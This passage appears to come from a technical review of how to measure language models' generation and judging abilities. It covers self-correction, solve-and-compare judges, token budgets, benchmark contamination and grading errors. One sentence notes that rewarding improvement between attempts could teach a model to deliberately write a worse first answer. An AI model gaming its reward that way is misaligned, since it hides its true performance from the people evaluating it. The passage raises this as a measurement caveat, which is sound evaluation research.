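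Training the model to imitate successful corrections mostly taught it not to change its answers. In one version, accuracy was 55.0% on both attempts because no answer changed between right and wrong. That is better than losing 11 points, but a model that accepted every answer it wrote would also score the same on both attempts.

Kumar and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on its own attempts. They first trained it to improve its second answers while keeping its first answers close to the original model's. Then they rewarded both answers, with a bonus for improving from the first to the second. They report a 15.6-point gain in self-correction, but this is relative to the original model, whose accuracy fell by 11.2 points from its first answers to its second. The trained model's second answers were about 4.4 points more accurate than its first,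 a modest but real improvement with no oracle at test time.

Rewarding a model for improving between attempts could in principle teach it to write a worse first answer, so the change between attempts needs to be read alongside final accuracy. Kumar and colleagues also found that the trained model did better when it used some of its attempts for revision than when it used them all for independent answers. Debate had not outperformed independent answers in the same comparison.

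### When outside feedback is legitimate

Feedback from outside the model is fair if it would also be available in real use. For example, running a program can produce an error message, and a web search can show that a date is wrong. *CRITIC* (2023) had models check their answers with such tools and found that, without them, self-correction brought modest gains or made answers worse. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that self-correction works when reliable outside feedback is available.

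Such results show that the model can use feedback, not that it can judge its own answers unaided. They can also exaggerate the benefit of revision if the tool is available only during review. Kamoi and colleagues object to studies that allow a web search during review but not during the first attempt, since searching first might have prevented the error. They accept running code as fair feedback, arguing that a model can't easily use an interpreter to improve its first draft. That was reasonable in 2024, but coding agents now routinely run code while they write, so a fair comparison today would let the generator run code too.

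With code, it also matters which tests the model sees. The model may use any tests that come with the programming problem, because any user would have them. The experimenter should grade the final program on different tests. If the same tests provide both the feedback and the grade, the loop ends exactly when the program counts as correct, which is oracle stopping again.

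## Judges that solve the problem again and solvers that check themselves

A judge deciding whether 17 × 24 is 408 can look for a mistake in the candidate's working. It can also ignore the working, multiply 17 by 24 itself and accept the candidate's answer if the two results match, in which case its judging score mostly measures how well it multiplies. Similarly, a solver that reasons before answering may check its product and correct it, and this checking counts towards its generation accuracy. The measured gap between generation and judging accuracy therefore partly reflects how much solving the judge did and how much checking the solver did.

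### A judge that can only solve

Suppose each question has one right answer. A judge solves the question with accuracy a and accepts the candidate only if it matches the judge's own answer. Let c be the chance that two wrong answers to a question are the same. If the judge's success doesn't depend on whether the candidate is right,

TPR = a

TNR = 1 − (1 − a) × c.

The judge accepts a right candidate whenever its own answer is right. It accepts a wrong candidate only if it makes the same mistake. With a = 0.6 and c = 0.5, the TPR is 60%, the TNR is 80% and the balanced accuracy is 70%. The measured gap is +10 points, although the judge has no skill beyond solving. In general,

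balanced accuracy − a = (1 − a) × (1 − c) / 2,

which is never negative and is largest for weak solvers. A model that solves 20% of the questions and rarely repeats a wrong answer (c = 0.1) would have a gap of +36 points. Stretching the judging score so that a constant verdict earns zero gives a − (1 − a) × c, or 40% in the first example, which puts the same judge 20 points behind its generation accuracy.

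Experimenters could measure this baseline instead of assuming it. They would sample a second answer from the model, have a program accept the candidate if it matches that answer, and score the program's verdicts. The model shows skill beyond solving if its own verdicts are better than the program's.

### When the same questions are hard for both

Independence is a poor assumption when a model judges its own answers, because it tends to fail the same questions each time. Let the model's chance of solving a question vary from one question to the next, with mean a and variance v. If c is the same for every question,

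TPR = a + v/a

TNR = 1 − c × [(1 − a) + v/(1 − a)].

Right candidates come mostly from easy questions, which the judge also tends to solve, so the true positive rate (TPR) rises. Wrong candidates come mostly from hard questions, which the judge solves less often, so the true negative rate (TNR) falls. The table keeps a at 60% and c at 0.5.

| Chance of solving each question | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
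|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 90% on half, 30% on the other half | 75% | 69% | 72% |
| 100% on three fifths, 0% on the rest | 100% | 50% | 75% |

Balanced accuracy rises only slightly here, and would fall if c were above two thirds. The apparent bias changes more, with TPR minus TNR going from −20 points to +50. A judge can therefore look strongly biased towards "yes" merely because it repeats its own mistakes.

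When the experimenter shows the judge the right answer to every question, the correlation doesn't affect the TPR, and a judge that only solves and compares has a TPR of exactly a. In Davidson and colleagues' experiment, GPT 5.4 could produce 50% of the basketball scores but accepted 80% of the right ones, so it must have accepted the right score for at least 60% of the games whose score it couldn't produce. It accepted only 12% of wrong scores, so a habit of saying yes can't explain this, and the model apparently recognised scores that it couldn't recall.

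### Do models judge better when they know the answer?

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested 11 judges on answers by three other models, using 21 sets of questions. The ordinary judging prompt already told the judge to solve the question itself and compare. The researchers also had each judge answer the questions separately, to compare its verdicts on questions it got right with its verdicts on questions it got wrong.

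On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score (here the harmonic mean of precision and TPR) of 89% on questions it had answered correctly and 33% on the others. The other ten judges showed the same pattern. This looks like strong evidence that judging depends on knowing the answer, but F1 also depends on the base rate. A judge that accepts everything has an F1 of 2b/(1 + b), which is 89% if 80% of the candidates are correct and 33% if 20% are. (These base rates are invented, but candidates are usually wrong more often on questions that the judge can't answer.)

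Lin and colleagues saw that the candidate's correctness was a confounder and controlled for it with a partial correlation. For each question, G is 1 if the judge solved it, J is 1 if its verdict was right and A is 1 if the candidate was right. With r for the ordinary correlation between two of these,

partial correlation = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √[(1 − r_GA²) × (1 − r_JA²)].

The partial correlation measures how strongly solving and judging are correlated after removing the linear effect of the candidate's correctness. It was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset in the main results, and never above 0.5. On MMLU-Pro it ranged from 0.13 to 0.29. By comparison, the judge with a = 0.6 and c = 0.5 would have a partial correlation of about 0.86 if 60% of the candidates were correct and the judge reached the same answer in both tasks.

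The researchers concluded that judging ability is largely independent of generation ability. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because each judge solved the question once in the generation test and again while judging. If those two attempts often gave different answers, the correlation between generating and judging correctly would be weak even for a judge that always solved the question and compared its answer with the one it was given. The result does show that whether a model solved a question on one occasion doesn't reliably predict its verdict on another.

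The researchers then gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, which made it work much more like a solve-and-compare judge. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. On MMLU-Pro questions that the judges had answered correctly, their scores on wrong candidates rose from 46–75% to 78–97%. Evidently the judges could often produce the right answer but had not used it properly when judging. The method made their verdicts worse on questions they had answered incorrectly, and on MMLU-Pro it helped only judges that could solve more than half of the questions.

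The highest correlations, up to 0.93, came from a writing test in which "solving" meant choosing the better of two responses or calling a tie. The judge then decided whether another model's choice was right. Both tasks are therefore judging tasks, and with only three possible answers, the judge can very easily compare its own choice with the other model's.

### Giving the judge a correct answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) used correct reference answers to measure how much a judge's own knowledge limits it. They collected 1,200 responses by six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Analysts with finance degrees marked each response, and the researchers dropped the 13% without a clear verdict.

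Five of the models then judged the responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with a reference that a person had written or corrected. The table gives agreement with the analysts as Cohen's κ, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
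| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

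Comparisons along a row are the safest because the candidates stay the same. When GPT-4o couldn't answer a question, a correct reference raised its κ from 0.16 to 0.81, so it had judged those questions poorly mostly because it lacked the right answer, not because it couldn't compare answers. Comparing the "right" and "wrong" rows is riskier because κ also depends on the base rate. That may be why GPT-4o with a human reference seems to do better on the questions it got wrong.

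The reference answer has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. References written by GPT-4o worked about as well as human ones if people had checked that they were correct. Wrong references made judges reject many correct responses, while reference answers to unrelated questions did not. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers they examined in the MT-Bench benchmark were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

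A judge given a reference may still solve the question for itself. Judges have sometimes detected that a reference was wrong and overruled it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in reference answers that conflicted with the judges' prior knowledge and found that the judges often failed to follow them. An experiment that supplies a reference therefore measures a mixture of comparison and prior knowledge, neither of which is the same as judging unaided.

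### Checking before the answer is final

A solver that checks its own work can also change the measured gap without any change in skill. The judge in the first worked example accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 60% of incorrect ones. Suppose the same model writes drafts that are right 60% of the time and checks each one before submitting it. If it rejects a draft, it writes a fresh answer, also right 60% of the time, and submits that without checking it. When it later acts as the judge, it gives the same verdict on any draft it has already checked.

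| | Hands in every draft | Checks its drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Generation accuracy | 60% | 72% |
| TPR on its own answers | 90% | 97.5% |
| TNR on its own answers | 60% | 26% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 62% |
| Measured gap | +15 | −10 |
| Verifier gain | +17 | +5 |

The model catches just as many errors in fresh drafts as before. But it has already replaced most of the wrong answers it can detect, so a second check finds few of the remaining errors.

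Lu and colleagues proposed that strong reasoning models gained little from judging their own answers because they already check their work while solving. To test this, they searched the solutions of 21 models for phrases that suggest spontaneous checking, such as "wait", "let me check", "reconsider" or "that's wrong". At least one such phrase appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models (Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1), but in only 1–2% from the Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models also gained the least from judging their own answers.

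Self-checking could also indirectly explain why post-trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers. In the example above, the share of wrong answers the model accepts rises from 40% to 74%, because the errors that remain are mostly ones it has already failed to notice.

The evidence is only suggestive because it rests on keyword matching. A single "wait" counts as a check, even in a problem about waiting for a bus. A solution that checks its answer by substituting x = 3 back into an equation may contain none of the keywords. The count also doesn't show whether checking changed any answers. If most checks only confirm the first answer reached, as *First Try Matters* suggests, the self-judging gain may be small because the model repeats its earlier verdict, rather than because it has already fixed the errors it can detect. Experimenters could investigate this by recording the first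 complete answer in each solution and having the model judge those answers as well as its final ones.

Training experiments also suggest that the two skills overlap. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, training three models only to judge their own solutions made them about as good at solving problems as training them only to solve. The models trained to judge also wrote much shorter solutions, which the paper attributes to fewer redundant checks. But these models may have practised solving during their training, so the result doesn't show which skill improved the other.

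### Equal token budgets

A judge that can write 4,000 tokens about a 1,000-token solution can solve the problem several times itself. An obvious control is to give solving and judging the same number of tokens. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) applied this control to the practical question of whether to use extra computation to generate more solutions or to check the ones already written.

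With S solutions and V checks of each, they calculate the cost as

C = S × (1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. Their trained judge wrote checks about twice as long as the solutions, so λ was 2. With 32 checks per solution, each solution costs 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 times as much as an unchecked one. Comparing the methods at an equal number of solutions hides nearly all of that cost.

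With Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the solution with the best average verdict matched majority voting while using a quarter as many solutions. But when both methods used the same amount of compute, majority voting was better until the compute budget became large.

| Model and problems | Extra computation for judging to match majority voting | Eventual improvement | Extra computation for that improvement |
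|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained as judge, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the last improvement is less than one problem. Judging was more useful on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, the trained Llama judge nearly doubled the score of majority voting, using 256 times the compute. Majority voting stops improving once the most common answer is settled, while a judge can still pick out a correct answer that is rare.

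Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing computation budget, C, between solutions and checks. For the trained Llama judge, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split would be about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks per solution. The best split also depends on the quality of the judge. The trained judge needed up to 16 times less computation than an untrained one to reach the same accuracy.

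Studies of self-correction use similar controls. Huang and colleagues matched the number of answers, and *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) matched the number of tokens. With the same number of tokens, repeated sampling beat Self-Refine and a similar method, Reflexion, in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Giving a solver and a judge equal budgets requires choosing which tokens to count. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), checking a problem took 44,761 output tokens and 71,628 input tokens on average, while one solution took 5,284 and 795. The budget for one check is therefore enough for 8 solutions if only output tokens count and 19 if both do. Neither count measures computation exactly, because input tokens usually take less computation to process than output tokens. The verifier certified 105 answers, of which 92 were right. With the smaller budget, accepting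 an answer only when all eight solutions agreed gave 35 answers, of which 29 were right. The difference of about 5 percentage points is too small to be convincing with so few answers.

Equal budgets control the total amount of work, but not how a model divides it. A solver with 4,000 tokens might spend 1,500 finding an answer and 2,500 checking it, while a judge with 4,000 might spend nearly all of them solving the problem again. Singhi and colleagues note that researchers can't control how a reasoning model splits its computation between finding a solution and verifying it. Experimenters can make re-solving harder by giving the judge too few tokens to finish a solution, but that may also cut off a legitimate check. Turning off the solver's reasoning removes the work it does to find an answer as well as the checking.

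Choosing tasks that are easier to check than to solve helps more. Lu and colleagues found larger verifier gains on sudoku, logical formulas and mathematics problems than on tests of general knowledge and science. But their sudokus had only 12 empty cells and their formulas at most eight variables, so the judge could still have re-solved many of them.

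## Test questions seen in training

A model that saw a question and its answer in training may not need to solve the question or check a proposed answer. Developers train models on text from much of the web, which includes many popular benchmarks. This contamination tends to raise scores, but not necessarily by the same amount for generation and judging. Any difference between the two increases changes the measured gap between them.

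Contamination means something slightly different for facts and for reasoning. A model can only know the capital of France from having read it, so the relevant variable is how often the fact appeared in training. A mathematics test is supposed to measure whether the model can work out the answer, so it is no longer a valid test if the model has read the solution.

### One decision or hundreds

A judge makes only one decision about a solution it remembers, while a generator has to reproduce every token. Suppose a model gets each token of a memorised solution right 99% of the time, and can't recover after a mistake. Its chance of reproducing T tokens is 0.99ᵀ, which is 86% for 15 tokens, 37% for 100 and 2% for 400.

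The risk may also fall as the solution goes on, because the model has more text to match against its memory. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found that in most of their models the loss roughly followed

loss at token t ≈ E + A × t^(−α).

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right token. When it is small, it is about equal to the chance of choosing a wrong one. Adding up the losses gives the chance of reproducing the whole solution:

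P(T) ≈ exp[−E × (T − 1) − A × (T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)].

The table shows three invented cases.

| Loss at token t | 15 tokens | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 87% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.1/t^0.5 | 56% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.1/t^1.5 | 86% | 84% | 83% |

In the last row, the risk falls so fast that a model almost always finishes once it gets through the first few tokens. The researchers call this *deterministic lock-in* and associate it with heavy contamination. So length should make judging and generation results differ when a model has memorised a solution weakly, but much less when it has memorised it well.

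This calculation works best for weak models and long solutions. A model that is good at mathematics can depart from the memorised text and still reach the right answer. Length also matters little when the answer is a single word, or when the model has memorised only the final answer.

### Copies of a mathematics test

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how contamination affects generation by training small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, from scratch. The training data contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with full solutions. For each model size, they kept the total amount of training text fixed, so more copies meant less ordinary text.

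With ten or fewer copies of the test set in their training data, the models did about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped close to its maximum. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up about 2% of the largest model's training data and 20% of the smallest model's.

The models had memorised the text without learning the mathematics. Even after training on 316 copies, their accuracy was at most 0.04% on problems that were reworded but kept the same numbers, and zero on problems that kept the wording but had different numbers. Models this small can hardly do competition mathematics, so the result doesn't rule out that a larger model would learn something useful from seeing the solutions.

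The high scores also depended on the sampling temperature. At temperature 0, a model always writes its most probable token, so it reproduces a memorised token whenever that token ranks first. At temperature 1, it writes a token with a probability of 90% only nine times in ten. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved accuracy in models trained on ten or fewer copies, but cut it by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models. After 1,000 copies, this removed the whole advantage of contamination.

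The higher temperature reduced accuracy more on longer solutions. With 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens. Sampling can go wrong only once in a one-word verdict, so on a contaminated benchmark the choice of temperature alone could change the measured gap between generating and judging.

The researchers didn't ask their models to judge anything, but one result suggests that a model can assign unusually high probability to a solution long before it can write that solution out. They used the models trained on clean data to estimate the lowest loss on the test that any amount of computation could achieve without contamination. Almost all the models that had seen even one copy of the test were already below that limit, although the exact limit is doubtful because the estimate extrapolates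 a long way from small models. A model might make use of that higher probability when judging answers.

### Teaching models invented facts

Davidson and colleagues measured both skills on the same facts. They invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten differently worded sentences for each. They then trained eight open models from four families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on these sentences. The models never saw the facts as questions during training.

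All eight models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. For a time, a model could judge well above chance while almost never writing the right answer. The gap usually closed with more training, though the smallest Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss fell steadily throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would not see the gap open or close.

The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score, especially in the larger models and in those that had studied the invented facts for longer.

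The wrong statements in these tests were fairly easy to reject, because they linked an invented name to something real, such as Hoibalbali to malaria. A model could do well by noticing that two strange names belong together. A second invented drug would be harder to reject as the cure for Axzazari disease, and using such statements might delay when judging becomes more accurate than generating.

A third experiment shows how much the choice of wrong candidates can matter. The researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and trained the models again. The models then wrote the new answer and almost stopped writing the old one, but they accepted both when judging. The new sentences did not indicate that the old answer was wrong. An experimenter who used the old answers as wrong candidates would therefore measure a much lower TNR than one who used random names.

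Commercial models show a weaker version of this with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American chart of popular songs. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were better at rejecting a random top-ten song than one that held the given rank a week earlier or later. The difference was smaller for songs from five weeks away.

### Stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Nobody outside the companies that train commercial models knows how often a model saw a particular fact, so Davidson and colleagues used the amount of news coverage as a rough guide. They asked about closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index, which get the most coverage; professional basketball scores, which get less; and winning lottery numbers, which get very little. The facts dated from 2002 to 2024, and the researchers assumed that the web covers recent events more fully.

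The results fell into the same three stages as in the experiments with invented facts. For the most obscure facts, the models could neither produce nor judge the answer. With more coverage, they could judge it but often could not produce it, and with the most coverage they could do both. Stock prices reached the last stage at earlier dates than basketball scores, while lottery numbers did not fully reach it for any year.

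This ordering fits the idea of two exposure thresholds, but the tasks also differed in ways other than coverage. A lottery answer has six numbers and a stock price is only one, so a generator has more chances to get the lottery answer wrong. The researchers also created the wrong candidates differently for each task, moving stock prices by up to 2%, basketball scores by up to 10 points and two of the lottery numbers by up to 20.

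The averages also overstate judging's lead over generation. Across the three subjects, GPT 5.4 produced 45% of the correct answers and had a balanced accuracy of 73% as a judge, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65% and 83%. Rescaling the judging scores so that a constant verdict earns zero lowers them to 46% for GPT 5.4 and 66% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 1 point above each model's generation score. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, had a raw gap of 39 points because it produced no correct answers and had a balanced accuracy of 39%, which is worse than always giving the same verdict. The middle stage still appears in particular subjects and years, such as the basketball scores from around 2013, where judging was 18 points ahead after rescaling.

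### What exposure should do to the gap

If judging answers takes less exposure to the test questions than generating them does, contamination should first widen the measured gap between the two abilities and then close it. The first row of this invented example covers questions the model has never seen.

| Exposure | Generation accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Measured gap | Gap after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
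| None | 40% | 70% | +30 | 0 |
| Light | 42% | 85% | +43 | +28 |
| Heavy | 95% | 98% | +3 | +1 |

On either scale, the gap is largest at light exposure, so two models with the same skills could have very different gaps because one developer's training data included a few more copies of the test. Later training could also move a model from the last row back towards the middle row, since the models in the experiment with invented facts lost the ability to produce answers before the ability to judge them.

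This pattern is inferred from two studies with different tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues trained models from scratch on long mathematical solutions and measured only generation. Davidson and colleagues added short facts to models that had already received general training. Neither study shows that light exposure to a mathematics benchmark makes a model better at judging answers to it.

Some evidence from real facts suggests the same thing. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it, with or without a question at the end. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. When asked about the stored facts without that passage and without reasoning first,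 it could recall 84.6% of those from the most visited pages but only 63.3% of those from the least visited.

In the same study, questions were harder for models to answer when they reversed the order of the original text, such as asking which band first played at a certain club when the article named the band before the club. In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder than the others. This comparison is still useful even though a list of options allows guessing and elimination, because both kinds of question had that advantage. Reasoning before answering reduced the difference between rare and popular facts. The gap between recognising and recalling a fact therefore depends on both how the model answers and how often it saw the fact.

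*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) gives a further example of recall being more fragile than recognition. After a model was trained on a specialised subject, its score on free-text trivia fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice exams held steady. The exams asked different questions from the trivia test, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison on the same facts.

### The closest thing to a direct test

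A direct test would vary how often a model saw each test question in training, then measure generation and judging on the same questions. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens, and randomly chose how many times, from 0 to 256, to insert each test question, invented biography or other text.

For the biographies, the researchers had models choose a missing detail from a list of candidates and also write it themselves. With enough surrounding text in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was almost always right about details it had seen 16 times. Accuracy fell significantly when the prompt gave only the person's name. Neither task tests binary verdicts, since choosing from a list is selection and the researchers were studying leaks of private information. But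 the models and data are public, so an experimenter could add yes-or-no questions and calculate the measured gap at every number of copies.

In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, however, one copy of the test questions was enough to raise accuracy both on trivia questions, where the models had to write the answer, and on two tests where they chose between candidates. Generation may therefore lag very little when answers are short.

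The number of copies alone was also a poor predictor of how well models remembered a text. Models remembered the same text less well when the training data were larger, and they forgot text that appeared only in the first quarter of training. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that extra training on fresh text weakened the effect of contamination, so their figure of 100 copies isn't a threshold for other models.

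The format in which a model saw the material also matters. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) compares two models that received different training on how to respond to requests before they learned the same capital cities. Both could complete sentences like those in their training equally well, but when the prompt was formatted as a list, one was right 97% of the time and the other 0.2%. An experimenter could therefore find that contamination helps judging more than generation, or the reverse, merely because the test resembles the format in which the model saw the material.

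### When exposure makes judging worse

Contamination can also reduce the judging score. WinoGrande is a test of common sense in which the model fills a blank with one of two options. Many of its sentences come in nearly identical pairs with opposite answers. Wei and colleagues found that models that had seen one sentence of a pair in training did worse on the other than on new sentences. Models that had seen the questions as multiple choice were also less accurate when tested on them as sentences to complete, and accuracy fell further with more copies in the training data. A judge with the same weakness might accept an answer it remembered, even though the question had changed slightly.

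A flawed answer key can have a similar effect. Suppose the key to a 100-question test has five wrong answers, and people correct the labels for the judging test but not for the generation test.

| Model | Generation score | Judging score | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every question correctly | 95% | 100% | +5 |
| Has memorised the original key | 100% | 95% | −5 |

A hypothetical model that has memorised an answer key with five errors gets credit for repeating them when it generates answers, but loses points for accepting them when it judges answers against a corrected key. Contamination can therefore reverse the sign of the gap between generation and judging scores, even when the questions stay the same. Most of the difference would disappear if both tests used the original key.

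Models that have seen a multiple-choice exam may also remember its wrong options. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, hid one wrong option in each of 513 MMLU questions, told six models which option was right and asked them to fill in the missing one. On average, the models reproduced the exact wording 14.2% of the time. The researchers assumed that a model that had not seen the question would have about zero chance of doing this. That estimate is probably too low, because some MMLU questions have options such as "True, False" and "False, True", where a model can work out the missing option from the other three.

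Memorizing a wrong option from a test question could make a model better or worse at judging that option. If the model memorized that the option was wrong, it will reject it more easily, but this does little to help it write the right answer. If it memorized only that the option appeared with the question, it may accept the option because it is familiar. An experimenter could test for these effects by comparing how often the judge rejects the original wrong options and new ones of similar difficulty.

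### What the controls leave open

Researchers can search the training data for test questions only when the data are available, and *Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filters based on matching text can't exclude paraphrases. For closed models, researchers have to infer from the model's behaviour whether it has seen the questions. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies which found that no detection method worked reliably in all settings.

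Inventing the facts gives the experimenter full control over exposure, but it also makes the exposure unusually clean. Ten short sentences all state the fact directly, whereas real texts mention facts in passing, contradict each other and go out of date. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they added their facts after the models' main training, and that a direct test during that training remains to be done. Experiments with invented facts also can't measure how much contamination affects the gap on an existing benchmark.

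Changing the numbers in a problem keeps the method the same but makes the memorised answer wrong. For example, 17 × 24 might become 18 × 23. The generator and the judge both need the new question, and the judge also needs new candidate answers. It helps to include the old answer, 408, because a judge that accepts it may be relying on memory. But the new numbers can make a problem easier or harder, so a change in the gap between generating and judging isn't necessarily due to contamination.

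Rewording a question is a less reliable way to test whether a model has memorised it. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that scores also fell on reworded WinoGrande questions that weren't in the models' training data, so a fall doesn't prove that a model had memorised the original. Reddy M and Karmakar reworded 100 MMLU questions and found that scores fell by an average of 5.1 points across six models, but GPT-4o's score rose by 8.9. GPT-4o had written the new versions, which may have helped it.

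Questions newer than the training data are a better control for reasoning, provided they aren't close copies of old ones. But there are often few new questions. With 30 new competition problems and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error of the generation score alone is 9 percentage points. This control doesn't work for facts, because a model can't know the score of a game played after its training. The experimenter would only be measuring the first stage, in which neither skill has developed.

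Researchers can also write new questions, or have models write them. *Silencer* (2025) describes several models that did relatively better on public benchmarks written by people than on new questions written by models. A statistical test flagged some of these models as contaminated, including QwQ-32B in mathematics. The test uses various models' scores on the new questions to predict how well a model should do on the public benchmark, so it relies on both sets of questions measuring the same skills.

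Keeping the test private prevents most leaks, but *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that it makes results harder for outsiders to check. Replacing the questions regularly avoids that problem but makes models harder to compare over time. A developer who reports that the gap between generating and judging has narrowed from one model to the next would have to show that the new questions didn't cause the change.

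Random insertion, as in *Hubble*, deals most directly with the differences between questions. Chance decides which questions the model sees, so the seen and unseen ones are equally difficult on average. Subtracting the measured gap on the unseen questions from the gap on the seen ones therefore estimates the effect of exposure. However, this method requires training a model for the purpose, and the estimate may not hold for a much larger model with different training data.

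## Errors in grading the generated answers

To calculate a judge's TPR and TNR, an experimenter has to know which candidates are correct, and in most of these experiments a grader decides that. The grader's task is much easier than the judge's because the grader has the reference answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen3-32B gave the right verdict on 95.8% of responses with the reference answer and 78.9% without it. But graders still make mistakes, and one mistake can count against a model twice, as a solver and as a judge.

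### From the model's text to a verdict

A typical grader for mathematics is a program that finds the final answer in the model's text, normalises it (by removing spaces and dollar signs, for instance) and compares it with the reference answer. Each step can fail, and the reference answer may be wrong. No single program makes all the mistakes in this table.

| Where it goes wrong | Model's answer | Reference | Result |
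|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer | "So it's 12", without the box that the prompt asked for | 12 | The program finds nothing |
| Finding the answer | A solution that reaches the length limit before its last line | 12 | The program finds nothing, or takes a number from the working |
| Normalising | 1/2 with a full stop after it | 1/2 | Rejected |
| Comparing | 12/36 | 1/3 | Rejected |
| Comparing | 180 minutes | 3 hours | Rejected |
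| Comparing | 10,001 | 10,000 | Accepted |
| The reference | 3 | 0, by mistake | Rejected |

Many prompts ask the model to put its final answer in a box, using a LaTeX command. Some graders look elsewhere for the answer if the box is missing. The grader in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) searched school mathematics solutions for the benchmark's own answer marker, for a box, or for the words "the answer is", and otherwise took the last number in the text. Taking the last number recovers some answers, but it would extract 3 instead of 12 from "Anna has 12 apples, 3 more than Ben".

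A grading program can also find the answer but misread it. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes one that dropped the exponent when reading a². In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), two of three programs rejected a correct answer because the model had split it between two boxes.

Extraction fails far more often for some models than for others. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching program couldn't extract an answer from 1.3% of Gemma-3 27B's outputs on MMLU-Pro, compared with 47.4% for a Llama-3 model with 3 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a science exam, it failed on 97.6% of one small model's outputs. Some of these models didn't follow the instructions, but that is weak evidence about whether they could answer the questions correctly.

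In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested the later steps of grading by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or using a different LaTeX command for the same fraction. Four widely used setups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were meant to handle. Two were settings of the same library, Math-Verify, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites. With Math-Verify's default setting, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, which should be easy to fix. Models don't produce all these variants equally often, so these figures aren't error rates for an actual test.

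One of Xin's setups also accepted wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of one in 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the right number was 10,000 or more, and none when that number was smaller.

### How one mistake changes both scores

Let a be the true generation accuracy, m the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and f the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. Then

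measured generation accuracy = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f.

Some of the answers that the grader labels wrong are really right. Their share is

q = a × m / [a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − f)].

If the judge treats the correct answers that the grader missed like any other correct answers, and incorrect answers likewise,

measured TNR = (1 − q) × TNR + q × (1 − TPR).

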